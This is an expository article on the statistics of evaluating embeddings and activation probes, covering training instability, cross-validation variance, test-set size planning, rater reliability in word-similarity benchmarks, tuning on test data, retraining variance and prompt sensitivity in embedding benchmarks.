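Suppose a researcher draws many training sets of the same size and trains a probe on each. The true accuracies of these probes differ, with a standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{train}}$. For one training set and one test set of $n$ items, the standard error of the score is about

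$$\text{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}$$

where $p$ is the average accuracy. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, call the first term evaluation noise and the second training instability. The table gives the standard error in points for an accuracy of 70%.

| Test items | $\sigma_{\text{train}}=0.5$ | $\sigma_{\text{train}}=2$ | $\sigma_{\text{train}}=4$ |
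|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 4.1 |

A larger test set reduces only the evaluation noise. If the training set is so small that $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is 4 points, 5,000 test items are hardly better than 1,000. McNemar's test doesn't account for training noise either. It can show that one trained probe beats another on texts like those in the test set, but the order might have been reversed with another training set.

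Enevoldsen and colleagues reduce the training noise by training a logistic regression ten times, each time on a new draw of 8 to 16 texts per label. If $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is 4 points for one draw, it is about 1.3 points for the average of ten independent draws. Most of the evaluation noise remains, because all ten probes tend to fail on the same hard test texts.

### A second split with a different winner

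An early warning about splits came from graph neural networks. These models learn a representation for each node in a network, such as a paper in a citation network, from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. Researchers had tested many of them on one standard split of three citation datasets, with only 20 labelled papers per class for training. Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018), in *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, ran four models on the standard split and on a second random split of the same size. In their main experiment, they averaged over 100 splits, with 20 random initialisations for each. The accuracies on two of the datasets were:

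| Model | CORA, standard | CORA, second | CORA, 100 splits | PubMed, standard | PubMed, second | PubMed, 100 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9 | **79.0** | 81.5 | **79.0** | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| GAT | **82.8** | 77.9 | **81.8** | 77.0 | 69.5 | **78.7** |
| MoNet | 82.2 | 77.9 | 81.3 | 77.7 | **70.7** | 78.6 |
| GraphSAGE (max pooling) | 77.4 | 74.5 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 70.3 | 76.1 |

Shchur and colleagues call the second ranking completely different, which slightly overstates the change on CORA, where GraphSAGE came last both times. But the other three models are within a point of one another on average, so one split isn't enough to rank them. The second PubMed split was also unusual, since GCN's score on it was almost three standard deviations below its average.

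Most of the variation in accuracy on PubMed comes from training. Each model learned from 60 labelled papers, 20 for each of the three classes. The main experiment tested on nearly all of the other papers, almost 20,000, so the evaluation noise was about 0.3 points. GCN's accuracy still had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across splits and initialisations. A probe on fixed embeddings would probably vary less, because a graph network also has to learn the representation from those 60 papers.

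*Graph as a feature* (2024) reports that the splits still commonly differ a little from one study to the next, which makes it hard to tell a better model from a change in the setup. It cites the 2018 results as its example.

### Repeated splits and cross-validation

The usual remedy is to average over several splits. The researcher can divide the items into training and test sets at random several times, or use K-fold cross-validation. In K-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the items once into $K$ equal blocks, and each block serves as the test set for a probe trained on the rest. With 1,000 texts and five folds, each probe trains on 800 texts, and every text appears in a test set exactly once.

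Five random splits with 200 test texts each would leave about a third of the texts untested and test others several times, which adds noise. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) proves that at a given training size, K-fold cross-validation has the smallest possible variance, apart from effects that involve several items jointly.

The scores from different folds aren't independent. Any two of the five probes share 600 of their 800 training texts, and the texts that test one probe help to train the other four. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, write the variance of the average over $n$ items, in folds of $m$ items, as

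$$\text{Var}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega+\frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one item's error, $\omega$ is the covariance between the errors on two items in the same fold, and $\gamma$ is the covariance between errors in different folds. The ordinary standard error includes only the first term. Even tiny covariances can matter because there are so many pairs of items. For 1,000 texts and an accuracy of 70%, the ordinary standard error is 1.4 points. If every pair of errors had a correlation of just 0.001, the true standard error would be 2.0 points.

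Bengio and Grandvalet prove that no formula can estimate the variance of a cross-validation average without bias for every kind of data. One dataset gives only one such average, which doesn't show how much these averages vary. Repeating cross-validation with new folds doesn't help, because it reuses the same items. In their experiments, ignoring the covariances between test errors could cause an error as large as the variance. These covariances mattered much less when the sample was large and the trained models were nearly the same for every training set.

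A rough correction is available for repeated random splits. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, take the average gap $\bar g$ between two methods over $J$ splits and the standard deviation $s$ of the gap across splits, and compute

$$t=\frac{\bar g}{s\sqrt{\frac1J+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}}$$

An uncorrected t-test leaves out the second fraction. Suppose one embedding model leads another by an average of 1 point over 100 splits, with a standard deviation of 2 points and four times as many training texts as test texts. The uncorrected $t$ is 1/(2 × 0.1) = 5, which looks like overwhelming evidence. The corrected value is 1/(2 × √0.26) = 0.98, which is not significant. Without the correction, running more splits could make almost any gap significant.

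Nadeau and Bengio tried both tests on samples of 300 items from a letter-recognition dataset. The uncorrected test produced far more false positives than intended, while the corrected test usually produced about the intended number or slightly fewer. The correction assumes that the error on a test item doesn't depend on which items trained the classifier, so it suits stable probes best.

Repeated splits are still worth running. Eve and colleagues measured how many times as large a single test set would have to be to match the precision of $K$ splits. Under Nadeau and Bengio's assumption, this factor is $K/(1+(K-1)t)$, where $t$ is the share of items used for testing. With 20% of the items in each test set, the factor is 4.2 for 20 splits and 4.9 for 200, and it can never exceed 5. Ridge regression, a linear method, matched this almost exactly in their simulations, with 4.1 and 4.8. Less stable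 methods gained more, and a small neural network reached 10 after 200 splits. A logistic-regression probe probably behaves like ridge regression. If so, splitting 1,000 texts many times would give nearly the precision of a 1,000-text test set, and would require more computing but no extra labels.

These gains apply only to evaluation noise. Eve and colleagues also found that more splits made the better method more likely to have the higher average, but did not make a significance test within one dataset better at detecting the difference.

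Averaging can also change the winner. After fine-tuning on 3,000 Yelp reviews, XLM-RoBERTa beat BERT in 70% to 85% of single splits, but BERT's average was slightly higher because XLM-RoBERTa occasionally failed badly. Larger test sets didn't reveal this, but averaging 20 splits put BERT first 56% of the time. The average is the right guide for someone who will train once and use the result. A developer who can spot a failed run and repeat it may reasonably prefer XLM-RoBERTa.

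### Planning a probing dataset

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, proposed a way to choose the size of a probing dataset before collecting all of it. It compares two configurations, each consisting of an embedding model and a type of probe, on the same task:

1. Collect a small pilot dataset and measure the accuracy of both configurations.
2. If the accuracies are nearly equal, repeat the pilot on other samples. If the two remain indistinguishable, the comparison has probably "collapsed", which means that more data would not separate them.
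3. Otherwise, put half the accuracy gap into a bound from learning theory and solve for the number of training items.
4. Add a validation set and a test set. In the experiments, each was a quarter of the size of the training set.

The researchers checked the recommended sizes by estimating power through simulation. They trained probes with five random seeds on subsets of SentEval, a collection of sentence-probing tasks. For each seed, they repeatedly sampled from the test items, applied McNemar's test, and calculated the share of significant results. The table shows the smallest test set they tried that reached 80% power.

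| Task | Comparison | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| Have two words swapped places? | BERT and a copy damaged by training on scrambled text | 256 |
| How long is the sentence? | logistic regression and a small neural network, both on BERT | 3,072 |
| Is the sentence in the past or present tense? | BERT and averaged GloVe word vectors | 4,096 |
| Have two words swapped places? | logistic regression and a small neural network, both on BERT | more than 16,384 |

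For BERT and GloVe, 1,024 test items were not enough. The paired power formula gives a similar answer, requiring about 1,270 items to detect a gap of 3.5 points between probes that disagree on 20% of the sentences.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the last comparison fails. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the two probes still differed by an average of 1.3 points with 16,384 test items. A test of that size would have at least 80% power to detect a steady 1.3-point gap unless the probes disagreed on more than about 35% of the sentences, which would be a lot for two probes using the same vectors. More likely, the gap varied between training runs. If so, more runs might show which type of probe is better on average, even though more test items would not.

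McNemar's test, in its usual squared form, also ignores the direction of a difference. If a badly trained probe makes the worse representation score significantly higher, the simulation still counts this as a success. High power in these simulations therefore means that the two probes usually differ, but doesn't guarantee that the same one scores higher each time.

### The bound behind the recommendations

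The recommended training sizes come from a bound on how far a probe can fall short of the best possible one. Let $\hat f$ be the probe that does best on $n$ training items, $f_*$ the probe that would do best on all possible items, and $|\mathcal F|$ the number of different probes that the training could produce. With probability at least $1-\delta$, their true accuracies differ by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}}$$

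If the best possible accuracies of two probes differ by $g$, their order can't reverse as long as each probe is within $g/2$ of its best. Setting the bound equal to $g/2$ gives $n=8\ln(2|\mathcal F|/\delta)/g^2$. Zhu and colleagues use $\delta=10^{-8}$.

A logistic-regression probe on vectors with $D$ entries has $D+1$ weights, and each weight can take $2^{32}$ values if it is stored in 32 bits. The choices multiply, so there are $(2^{32})^{D+1}$ possible probes, just as a lock with three wheels of ten digits each has 1,000 combinations. The paper incorrectly adds the choices and gets $2^{32}\times(D+1)$.

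The mistake looks smaller after taking the logarithm, but its effect is still large. For BERT's 768 entries, the paper's count gives $n\approx383/g^2$, while the correct count gives about $137{,}000/g^2$, 356 times as large. The table shows both estimates for BERT and GloVe on the tense task.

| Test items in the pilot | Gap in points | Recommended training items | With the right count |
|---|---|---|---|
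| 64 | 3.44 | 324,563 | 116 million |
| 256 | 4.92 | 158,315 | 56 million |
| 1,024 | 3.55 | 303,516 | 108 million |
| 4,096 | 0.91 | 4,600,037 | 1.6 billion |
| 16,384 | 3.20 | 373,513 | 133 million |

The paper's example is a probe trained on 65,536 items, using InferSent vectors with 4,096 entries each. The published bound is 0.039, or 3.9 points of accuracy. With the right count, the bound is 1.67, which is uninformative because two accuracies can't differ by more than 1. For BERT it is 0.72, which is no more useful for a two-way task where guessing already gets 50%.

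Even the published recommendations aren't much help for planning, because they range from 158,315 to 4.6 million for the same comparison. They vary this much because they depend on the square of the gap, and the pilot estimates of the gap were poor. Zhu and colleagues attribute such differences to badly trained probes. The choice of test items also adds uncertainty. With 64 test items and 20% disagreement, the gap has a standard error of 5.6 points. In the simulations, which don't depend on the bound, 16,384 training and 4,096 test items were enough.

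The paper also reports that the recommended sizes always had at least 80% power, but this was nearly certain in advance. A test set a quarter as large as the recommended training set has about $96/g^2$ items, while a paired test needs at most $7.84/g^2$ for 80% power, even if the two probes disagree on every item. If the pilot gap is roughly right, replacing 383 with any constant above about 31 would also have given at least 80% power, so the result is no evidence for the bound.

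A pilot is more useful for estimating how often the two probes disagree, which the power formula requires. Including several training draws in the pilot would also show whether training instability is large enough to matter.

### The winner can depend on the training size

The size of the training set affects the measured gap between two representations as well as the noise. When Zhu and colleagues compared BERT with InferSent on sentence length, the gap grew from 6.5 points with 768 training sentences to 19.6 points with 49,152. A pilot therefore estimates the gap only at its own training size, and the gap in the full study may be very different.

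The order of the representations can change as well. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) trained probes to recognise handwritten digits from three representations: the raw pixels, a network trained on photographs, and an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and restore images) trained on the digits. The table shows each probe's loss on new images, where lower is better.

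| Training images | Pixels | Photo network | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.54 | 0.88 | **0.70** |
| 31,936 | 0.10 | **0.05** | 0.13 |

The autoencoder went from first to last. Each result is an average over eight training samples, so an unlucky draw probably doesn't explain the change. The autoencoder seems to make it easy to learn the digits roughly, but it also seems to lose details that a probe with more data could use.

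Whitney and colleagues suggest fixing the target instead of the training set size, and reporting how many labelled items a probe needs to reach it. To reach a loss of 0.1, a probe needed 3,395 images with the photo network's representation and 31,936 with pixels. With the autoencoder's representation, it didn't reach that loss even with all the data. This measure is useful to someone who knows what accuracy an application requires. Someone with a fixed budget of 500 labels should compare representations at 500 labels, and a benchmark that trains on 16 texts per label may not rank them correctly for that budget.

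### Probes with a handful of examples

In recent work on language models, researchers often train probes on very little data. The probes' inputs are activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it reads a text. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) varied the training set from 2 to 1,024 examples on 113 yes-or-no tasks, but their test sets had at least 100 items and averaged 1,945. They tested whether probes work better on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of them zero. They found no average improvement at any training size.

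The performance measure is AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. On a balanced test set of 100 items, an AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.03, so single results from the smallest tests are weak evidence. The conclusion depends on the average over 113 tasks, which is much more precise.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied an even scarcer case, in which a developer has thousands of normal examples but only a few of the behaviour to detect. They trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples, with either an equal number of negatives or many more. For the five best types of probe, the extra negatives raised the AUC by 0.045 on spam e-mails (1,750 negatives) and by 0.055 on dishonest answers (340 negatives). With 50 to 150 positives, the gain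 almost disappeared.

Using a language model to double the number of spam examples raised the AUC slightly, by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number with real examples. Using it to multiply the number by 10 or 20 made the probes worse.

These results do not fully support the word "reliable" in the title. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for modern language models. When they tested the spam probes on text messages, the extra negatives raised the AUC by only 0.012 and lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 3.1 percentage points. They also average their results over ten random shuffles of the data, which is a sensible way to compare training methods. But a developer with three real examples has only one sample, and the probe trained on it could be much better or worse than the average.

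## What can a larger test set not fix?

Adding test items reduces only the error that comes from the choice of items. Suppose a test also has a bias $b$, so that a model's score would be wrong by $b$ even with unlimited items. The typical total error is then

$$\sqrt{b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the item scores. For a model with 70% accuracy and a bias of 3 points, the total error is 4.4 points with 200 items, 3.2 with 2,000 and 3.0 with 20,000. The 95% confidence interval for 20,000 items is only ±0.6 points wide, so it would almost never contain the right value. A bias that shifts all models equally leaves their order unchanged, but most of the biases below affect some models more than others.

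### Noisy ratings

A word-similarity test compares a model with human ratings, which contain errors of their own. If these errors are random, they lower the model's score by a predictable factor:

$$\rho_{\text{observed}}=\rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R}$$

This is the attenuation formula, which is exact for Pearson correlations and approximate for Spearman correlations. $R$ is the reliability of the ratings, meaning their expected correlation with a second set of ratings from equally many other people. The Spearman-Brown formula applies to raters as well as test items. If two raters' ratings correlate at $r$ on average, it gives the reliability of the average of $k$ raters' ratings.

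| Test set | Correlation between two raters | Raters per pair | Reliability of the average | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 0.61 | 13 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.67 | at least 36 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SimVerb-3500 | 0.61 | at least 10 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Under the same assumptions, the scores of one WordSim-353 rater should correlate at 0.76 with the average of the other twelve, close to the 0.756 that Hill and colleagues measured.

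The SimVerb figure is a correction. *SimVerb-3500* reported an agreement of 0.84, but Pilehvar, Kartsaklis and colleagues (2018) report in *CARD-660* that they could not reproduce it. They contacted SimVerb's creators, found an error in the calculation, and give the correct value as 0.612.

MEN doesn't fit the table because its published scores come from comparisons between pairs, not direct ratings. Two of its creators also rated all 3,000 pairs on a seven-point scale, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Batchkarov and colleagues found that the two ratings differed by more than two points on 313 pairs.

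Researchers often treat the correlation between two raters as the highest meaningful score for a model. By that standard, models had already solved WordSim-353 when Hill and colleagues wrote, since one scored 0.713. Hill and colleagues suggest comparing models with 0.756, one rater's correlation with the average rating, because a model's score is also a correlation with an average. But even 0.756 includes the noise of a single rater, which a model doesn't have. A model that scores 0.713 predicts the average rating about as well as a typical person does, and is still far below the limit of 0.98.

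More raters per pair would raise these limits only slightly. For all three sets, random rating noise is a minor problem.

### Can 660 pairs be better than 2,034?

Rater agreement looks much worse in the Rare Words set, which has 2,034 pairs with up to ten ratings each from online workers. Pilehvar and colleagues estimate the correlation between two raters' scores at only 0.40. To replace the set, they built CARD-660, which has 660 pairs rated by eight graduates or doctoral students in computational linguistics or related fields. Their ratings correlated at 0.81.

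If the errors were random, though, Rare Words would be a better test than CARD-660. Noise multiplies the gap between two models' scores by $\sqrt R$, where $R$ is the reliability of the ratings, and the standard error of the gap is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. A test's ability to separate two models therefore depends roughly on $nR$. The average of ten raters who correlate at 0.40 has a reliability of 0.87, so $nR$ is 2,034 × 0.87 ≈ 1,770 for Rare Words, compared with 660 × 0.97 ≈ 640 for CARD-660. Even with a single rating per pair, Rare Words would have the higher value, at 2,034 × 0.40 ≈ 810.

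With random errors, the limit on Rare Words would be about 0.93, and the best model in Pilehvar and colleagues' paper scores 0.62. They argue that models have little room left to improve because many already score above 0.40, but that argument fails for the same reason as it does for WordSim-353.

Their examples are stronger evidence because they show that the errors aren't random. *Tricolour* and *flag* average 5.80 out of 10, but *tricolor* and *flag* average 0.71. At the average variance between raters in this set, the difference is about 4.5 standard errors, so random noise is unlikely to explain it. *Bluejacket* and *submariner* got 0.43, although a bluejacket is a sailor and a submariner is a kind of sailor. *Decomposition* and *algebra* got 0.75, presumably because the raters thought of rotting and not of vectors. The raters had to say whether they knew each word, but somebody can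 know *decomposition* without knowing its mathematical meaning.

The attenuation formula assumes that raters make independent errors, and Rare Words breaks this assumption. If raters all miss the same meaning of a word, averaging their ratings keeps the mistake, however many raters there are. Adding pairs rated by similar people would add more mistakes of the same kind.

Mistakes that raters share can also reverse the order of two models. Suppose the ratings, averaged over unlimited raters, correlate at 0.8 with true similarity and at 0.6 with a shared misunderstanding that is unrelated to it. Model A correlates at 0.60 with true similarity and not at all with the misunderstanding, so it scores 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48. Model B correlates at 0.55 with true similarity and 0.10 with the misunderstanding, so it scores 0.44 + 0.06 = 0.50. Model B ranks higher although Model A is closer to true similarity,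 and adding pairs does not correct this. This could easily happen with rare meanings, since a model trained on few mathematics texts will miss the same meaning of *decomposition* that the raters miss.

A small clean set is therefore better when shared errors in the large set could shift the gap between two models by more than the small set's sampling error. This seems likely for Rare Words, though nobody has measured the shift. In CARD-660, raters were asked to look up all common meanings of each word, which reduces shared errors. They also rechecked any score that was at least one point from the average of the others, on a scale from 0 to 4. About 14% of scores were rechecked, and the correlation between raters rose from 0.81 to 0.89. The 0.81 figure is the better measure of agreement because the raters were no longer independent after the recheck.

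CARD-660 has cleaner ratings than Rare Words, but its scores are less precise. A score of 0.33 has a standard error of about 0.036 on CARD-660, compared with 0.020 on Rare Words. Four methods for representing rare words, all added to the same base embeddings, scored between 0.32 and 0.36 on CARD-660. These scores are too close to rank the methods confidently.

### More pairs or more ratings?

When the errors are independent, collecting more pairs is better than collecting more ratings per pair. Suppose a designer can pay for 10,000 ratings, and two raters correlate at 0.5. The two models below have true correlations of 0.70 and 0.68 with human judgment, and correlate at 0.9 with each other. The last row gives the result of Steiger's test on their expected scores.

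| | 10,000 pairs, one rating each | 1,000 pairs, ten ratings each |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the ratings | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Score of the better model | 0.495 | 0.667 |
| Score of the other model | 0.481 | 0.648 |
| Gap in points | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Steiger's $z$ | 3.7 | 1.8 |

Both scores are much lower with single ratings, and the gap is smaller too. But the larger number of pairs more than makes up for this, and only the first design is likely to give a significant result. In general, a budget of $T$ ratings gives

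$$nR=\frac{T\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

which is largest when $k=1$. The scores themselves are harder to interpret, since 0.495 looks poor for a model whose true correlation is 0.70.

Studies of other kinds of tests reached the opposite conclusion. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) simulated tests modelled on real datasets, such as tweets rated for offensiveness. With a fixed budget, as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results than fewer responses on more items. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that, for every dataset tested, 1,000 ratings or fewer in total could be enough on at least one metric, nearly always with more than ten ratings per item. The trade-off between the number of items and the number of ratings per item depended on the metric.

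These results don't contradict the table. Homan and colleagues also drew several responses per item from each model, whereas an embedding model gives one fixed cosine. One of their main metrics was mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's answer and the average rating. Rating noise can hide small differences much more on that metric than in a correlation. They also treat disagreement as part of the right answer, so if half of all people find a tweet offensive, a good model should reflect that split, which a single rating can't show.

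One person's errors on different pairs are often related, which is a more serious problem for single ratings. A strict rater, for example, gives low scores to everything. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for raters' behaviour across items increased the budget needed for significant results. On a toxicity dataset, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 when separate groups of raters handled separate batches.

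Word-similarity sets often use batches as well. SimLex-999 split its pairs into ten batches and included the same 20 pairs in each, so Hill and colleagues could compare the raters. They found 32 people whose ratings were on average more than a point too high or too low, and shifted their scores by a point. They also excluded 99 of the 500 participants, mostly for poor agreement with the others. A designer who collects only one rating for most pairs could still use a shared set like this to find careless raters and estimate $r$. The shared set wouldn't reveal mistakes that all the raters make, and fixing those requires better instructions, definitions or experts.

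### Items that don't match the use

Even perfect ratings don't help if the test set contains the wrong pairs. Batchkarov and colleagues argue that every application has its own kind of similarity. For example, "good acting" and "cluttered set" express opposite opinions of a play. A program that sorts reviews by sentiment should keep them apart, but one that looks for news about theatre should put them close together, so no single rating of the pair could be right for both.

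Existing tests can rate the same word pair differently. On a scale from 0 to 1, *chicken* and *rice* score 0.14 in SimLex-999 and 0.68 in MEN. WordSim-353 rates *bank* and *money* 8.5 out of 10, so a model whose vector for *bank* mostly reflects riverbanks scores worse, even if its users work in geography.

The choice of test words can be as misleading as the choice of ratings. Batchkarov and colleagues call the test words a "tidy" subset of real vocabulary, with no spelling variants, names or technical terms. Of the 827 verbs in SimVerb-3500, 677 come from the most frequent quarter of verbs in a large collection of British English. All the models tested on SimVerb-3500 did better on frequent verbs than on rare ones, and the difference was largest for those trained only on text. The models would therefore probably do worse in an application full of rare verbs than their scores on the full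 set suggest.

Rare Words includes only words from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations. CARD-660 also takes words from sources such as Twitter, biomedical texts and lists of names. Word2vec trained on Google News has no vector for at least one word in 10% of the Rare Words pairs and 75% of the CARD-660 pairs. It scores 0.45 on Rare Words and 0.07 on CARD-660. Doubling the size of Rare Words with more WordNet words wouldn't have revealed this weakness.

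The best remedy is to draw test items from the application itself. Faruqui and colleagues recommend comparing word vectors on the task they will serve, because earlier studies found no strong correlation between word-similarity scores and performance on tasks such as text classification and parsing. Pilehvar and colleagues object that task results also depend on the rest of the system and may not carry over to another task. Both points are right, so a developer building a search engine should test on searches, but one releasing embeddings for unknown uses needs several kinds of test.

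### Tuning on the test set

Developers choose many settings when they train an embedding model, such as vector length and the number of neighbouring words to consider. They should choose these using development data and use the test data only once, at the end. But most word-similarity sets have no standard division into development and test pairs. Faruqui and colleagues point out that anyone who adjusts a model to improve its score on such a set is tuning on the test data.

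A developer who tries 100 equally good settings and picks the one with the best score will tend to overestimate how good it is. If the settings' scores have a correlation of 0.9 across different samples of pairs, this selection effect makes the best score too high by about $2.51\times s\times\sqrt{0.1}$, where $s$ is the standard error of one score. With the standard errors estimated earlier for word2vec, that is 8.5 points on MC-30, 2.8 on WordSim-353 and 0.9 on MEN.

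A larger test set reduces this part of the problem, but it doesn't prevent developers from fitting a model to the test's systematic quirks. Models score higher on WordSim-353 when they place *coffee* near *cup*, so tuning on it favours settings that capture association. The tuned model would score well on new pairs with the same kind of ratings, but it might still be worse for building a thesaurus.

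Faruqui and colleagues list several remedies that researchers have tried. Some tuned on one word-similarity set and tested on the rest. Some chose the settings with the best average over many tasks, which makes it harder to overfit to one test but leaves no untouched data. Others divided each set themselves, but their results can't be compared with those of teams that used a different division. Dividing the sets also makes the scores less stable, because the ten sets that Faruqui and colleagues list have only about 780 pairs on average.

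*SimVerb-3500* solves the comparison problem with a standard split of 500 development pairs and 3,000 test pairs. Five hundred pairs are still few for choosing between similar settings. SymPat scored 0.276 on the development pairs and 0.347 on the test pairs, a difference of about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The two parts also aren't fully separate, because each verb appears in about eight pairs and many verbs are almost certainly in both parts.

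### Training the same model again

Two training runs of the same method can produce different embeddings, and a test of one run doesn't show how much they differ. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, measured this with four training methods, including word2vec and GloVe, on six collections of text. The collections came from two sections of *The New York Times*, two Reddit forums and two US appeals courts. For each method and collection, they trained 50 models in each of three ways:

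1. On the same documents in the same order, so that only the randomness of the method varies.
2. On the same documents in random order.
3. On a bootstrap sample of the documents.

They then chose 20 words per collection and measured how much each word's cosine similarity to other words varied across the 50 models. Changing the order of the documents added little variation. Bootstrap sampling added much more for three of the methods and somewhat more for the fourth, which already varied a lot because it randomly skips frequent words.

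The lists of nearest words changed too. In one word2vec model trained on the opinions of the 9th Circuit court, the closest words to *pregnancy* included *viability*, *abortion* and *fetus*. In another, they included *stepfather*, *groin* and *jaw*. The two lists of ten had no words in common. A historian with only the first model might conclude that the judges mainly associated pregnancy with abortion law.

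Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging cosines over several bootstrap samples, and said in their conference talk that about 20 are needed. Hellrich and Hahn had earlier advised against resampling the documents because it makes embeddings less stable. Whether to resample depends on the research question. A researcher studying how judges write has only a sample of their writing, and should include the variation that comes from sampling. If the goal is to compare two algorithms on one collection, the researcher can keep the documents the same and vary only the random starting point.

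These collections were deliberately small, from about 3,700 to 332,000 documents, and variation was greater when Antoniak and Mimno used only a fifth of each. Models trained on billions of words probably vary less. The experiment also measured cosine similarities, not benchmark scores, so we can't tell from it how often retraining would change a leaderboard.

For a comparison of two training methods, with $k$ runs of each, the standard error of the gap is roughly

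$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_D^2}{n}+\frac{2\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{k}}$$

where $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation of a method's score across runs. If $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is 1 point, a comparison of single runs has a standard error of at least 1.4 points, however many items the test has. Twenty runs of each method would reduce that minimum to 0.3. This is affordable for word vectors but rarely for large embedding models. A user choosing between two finished models can ignore the second term, since nobody is going to retrain them.

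### Prompt wording

Many recent embedding models take both a text and an instruction, or prompt, such as "Retrieve semantically similar text." The prompt's wording changes the vectors and therefore the score, but MTEB tests each model with only one prompt per task. *One prompt is not enough* tested six models on 11 English tasks, with about 40 reasonable prompts for each task. Language models generated the prompts, and the researchers checked a sample of 100 by hand.

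For a typical task, the standard deviation of scores across prompts was 2–6% of the average score. For some combinations of task and BGE model (a family of English embedding models), it was 30–45%. BGE's default prompt is "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:", even when the task is to recognise the sentiment of a tweet. BGE's reported score on that task was near the bottom of the range of scores from other prompts. But most models' reported scores were above their median score across prompts, which suggests that their developers tended to choose prompts that worked well on the benchmark.

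The table shows average ranks by Borda count, with 90% intervals from 1,000 redraws. "Best" and "worst" mean the prompts with the highest and lowest scores on each task.

| Model | All default prompts | Own best prompts, others default | Own best prompts, others worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| KaLM mini | 1.5 (1–2) | 1.5 (1–2) | 1.0 (1–1) |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 1.5 (1–2) | 1.5 (1–2) | 1.0 (1–1) |
| Multilingual E5 large | 3.0 (3–3) | 3.0 (3–3) | 1.0 (1–1) |
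| BGE large | 4.1 (4–5) | 3.9 (3–4) | 1.1 (1–2) |
| BGE base | 5.4 (5–6) | 4.4 (4–5) | 1.1 (1–2) |
| BGE small | 5.6 (4–6) | 4.2 (4–5) | 1.2 (1–2) |

Any of the six models can come first if somebody picks its best prompts and its rivals' worst. This is an extreme case, as the paper acknowledges, because developers who submit a model control only their own prompts. The middle column is more realistic and shows much smaller changes. According to the paper's text, BGE large rises from fifth to third and overtakes E5 when it uses its best prompts, but in the redraws its average rank improves only from 4.1 to 3.9, and E5 stays ahead on average.

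The intervals in the first column don't include uncertainty about prompts, because the researchers redrew the tasks and the sampled prompts but kept each default prompt fixed. E5's interval of 3–3 therefore means that its rank with default prompts hardly depends on which of the 11 tasks are counted. Its rank could still change if all six models used different reasonable prompts. The models have at most 0.6 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive to prompts.

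The paper recommends testing with several prompts and reporting the spread of scores, or training models to use a few fixed prompts. The first option suits users who will write their own prompts without testing them. Users who try several prompts can gain up to 10 points, so they should compare models using each model's best prompt, chosen on development data. Choosing it on the test data would be another form of tuning on the test set.

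Testing more prompts uses computing time that could go to more items. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* describes how to divide the budget using a D-study. The researcher estimates from existing results how much variance comes from each source, such as items, raters or prompts, and then calculates the reliability of different designs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applied a D-study to language models answering MMLU questions. Items were the largest source of variance, so the D-study design added questions first and extra prompts only when all 200 available questions were in use. At large budgets, its error was about half that of the standard method, which used one prompt and had no more questions to add.
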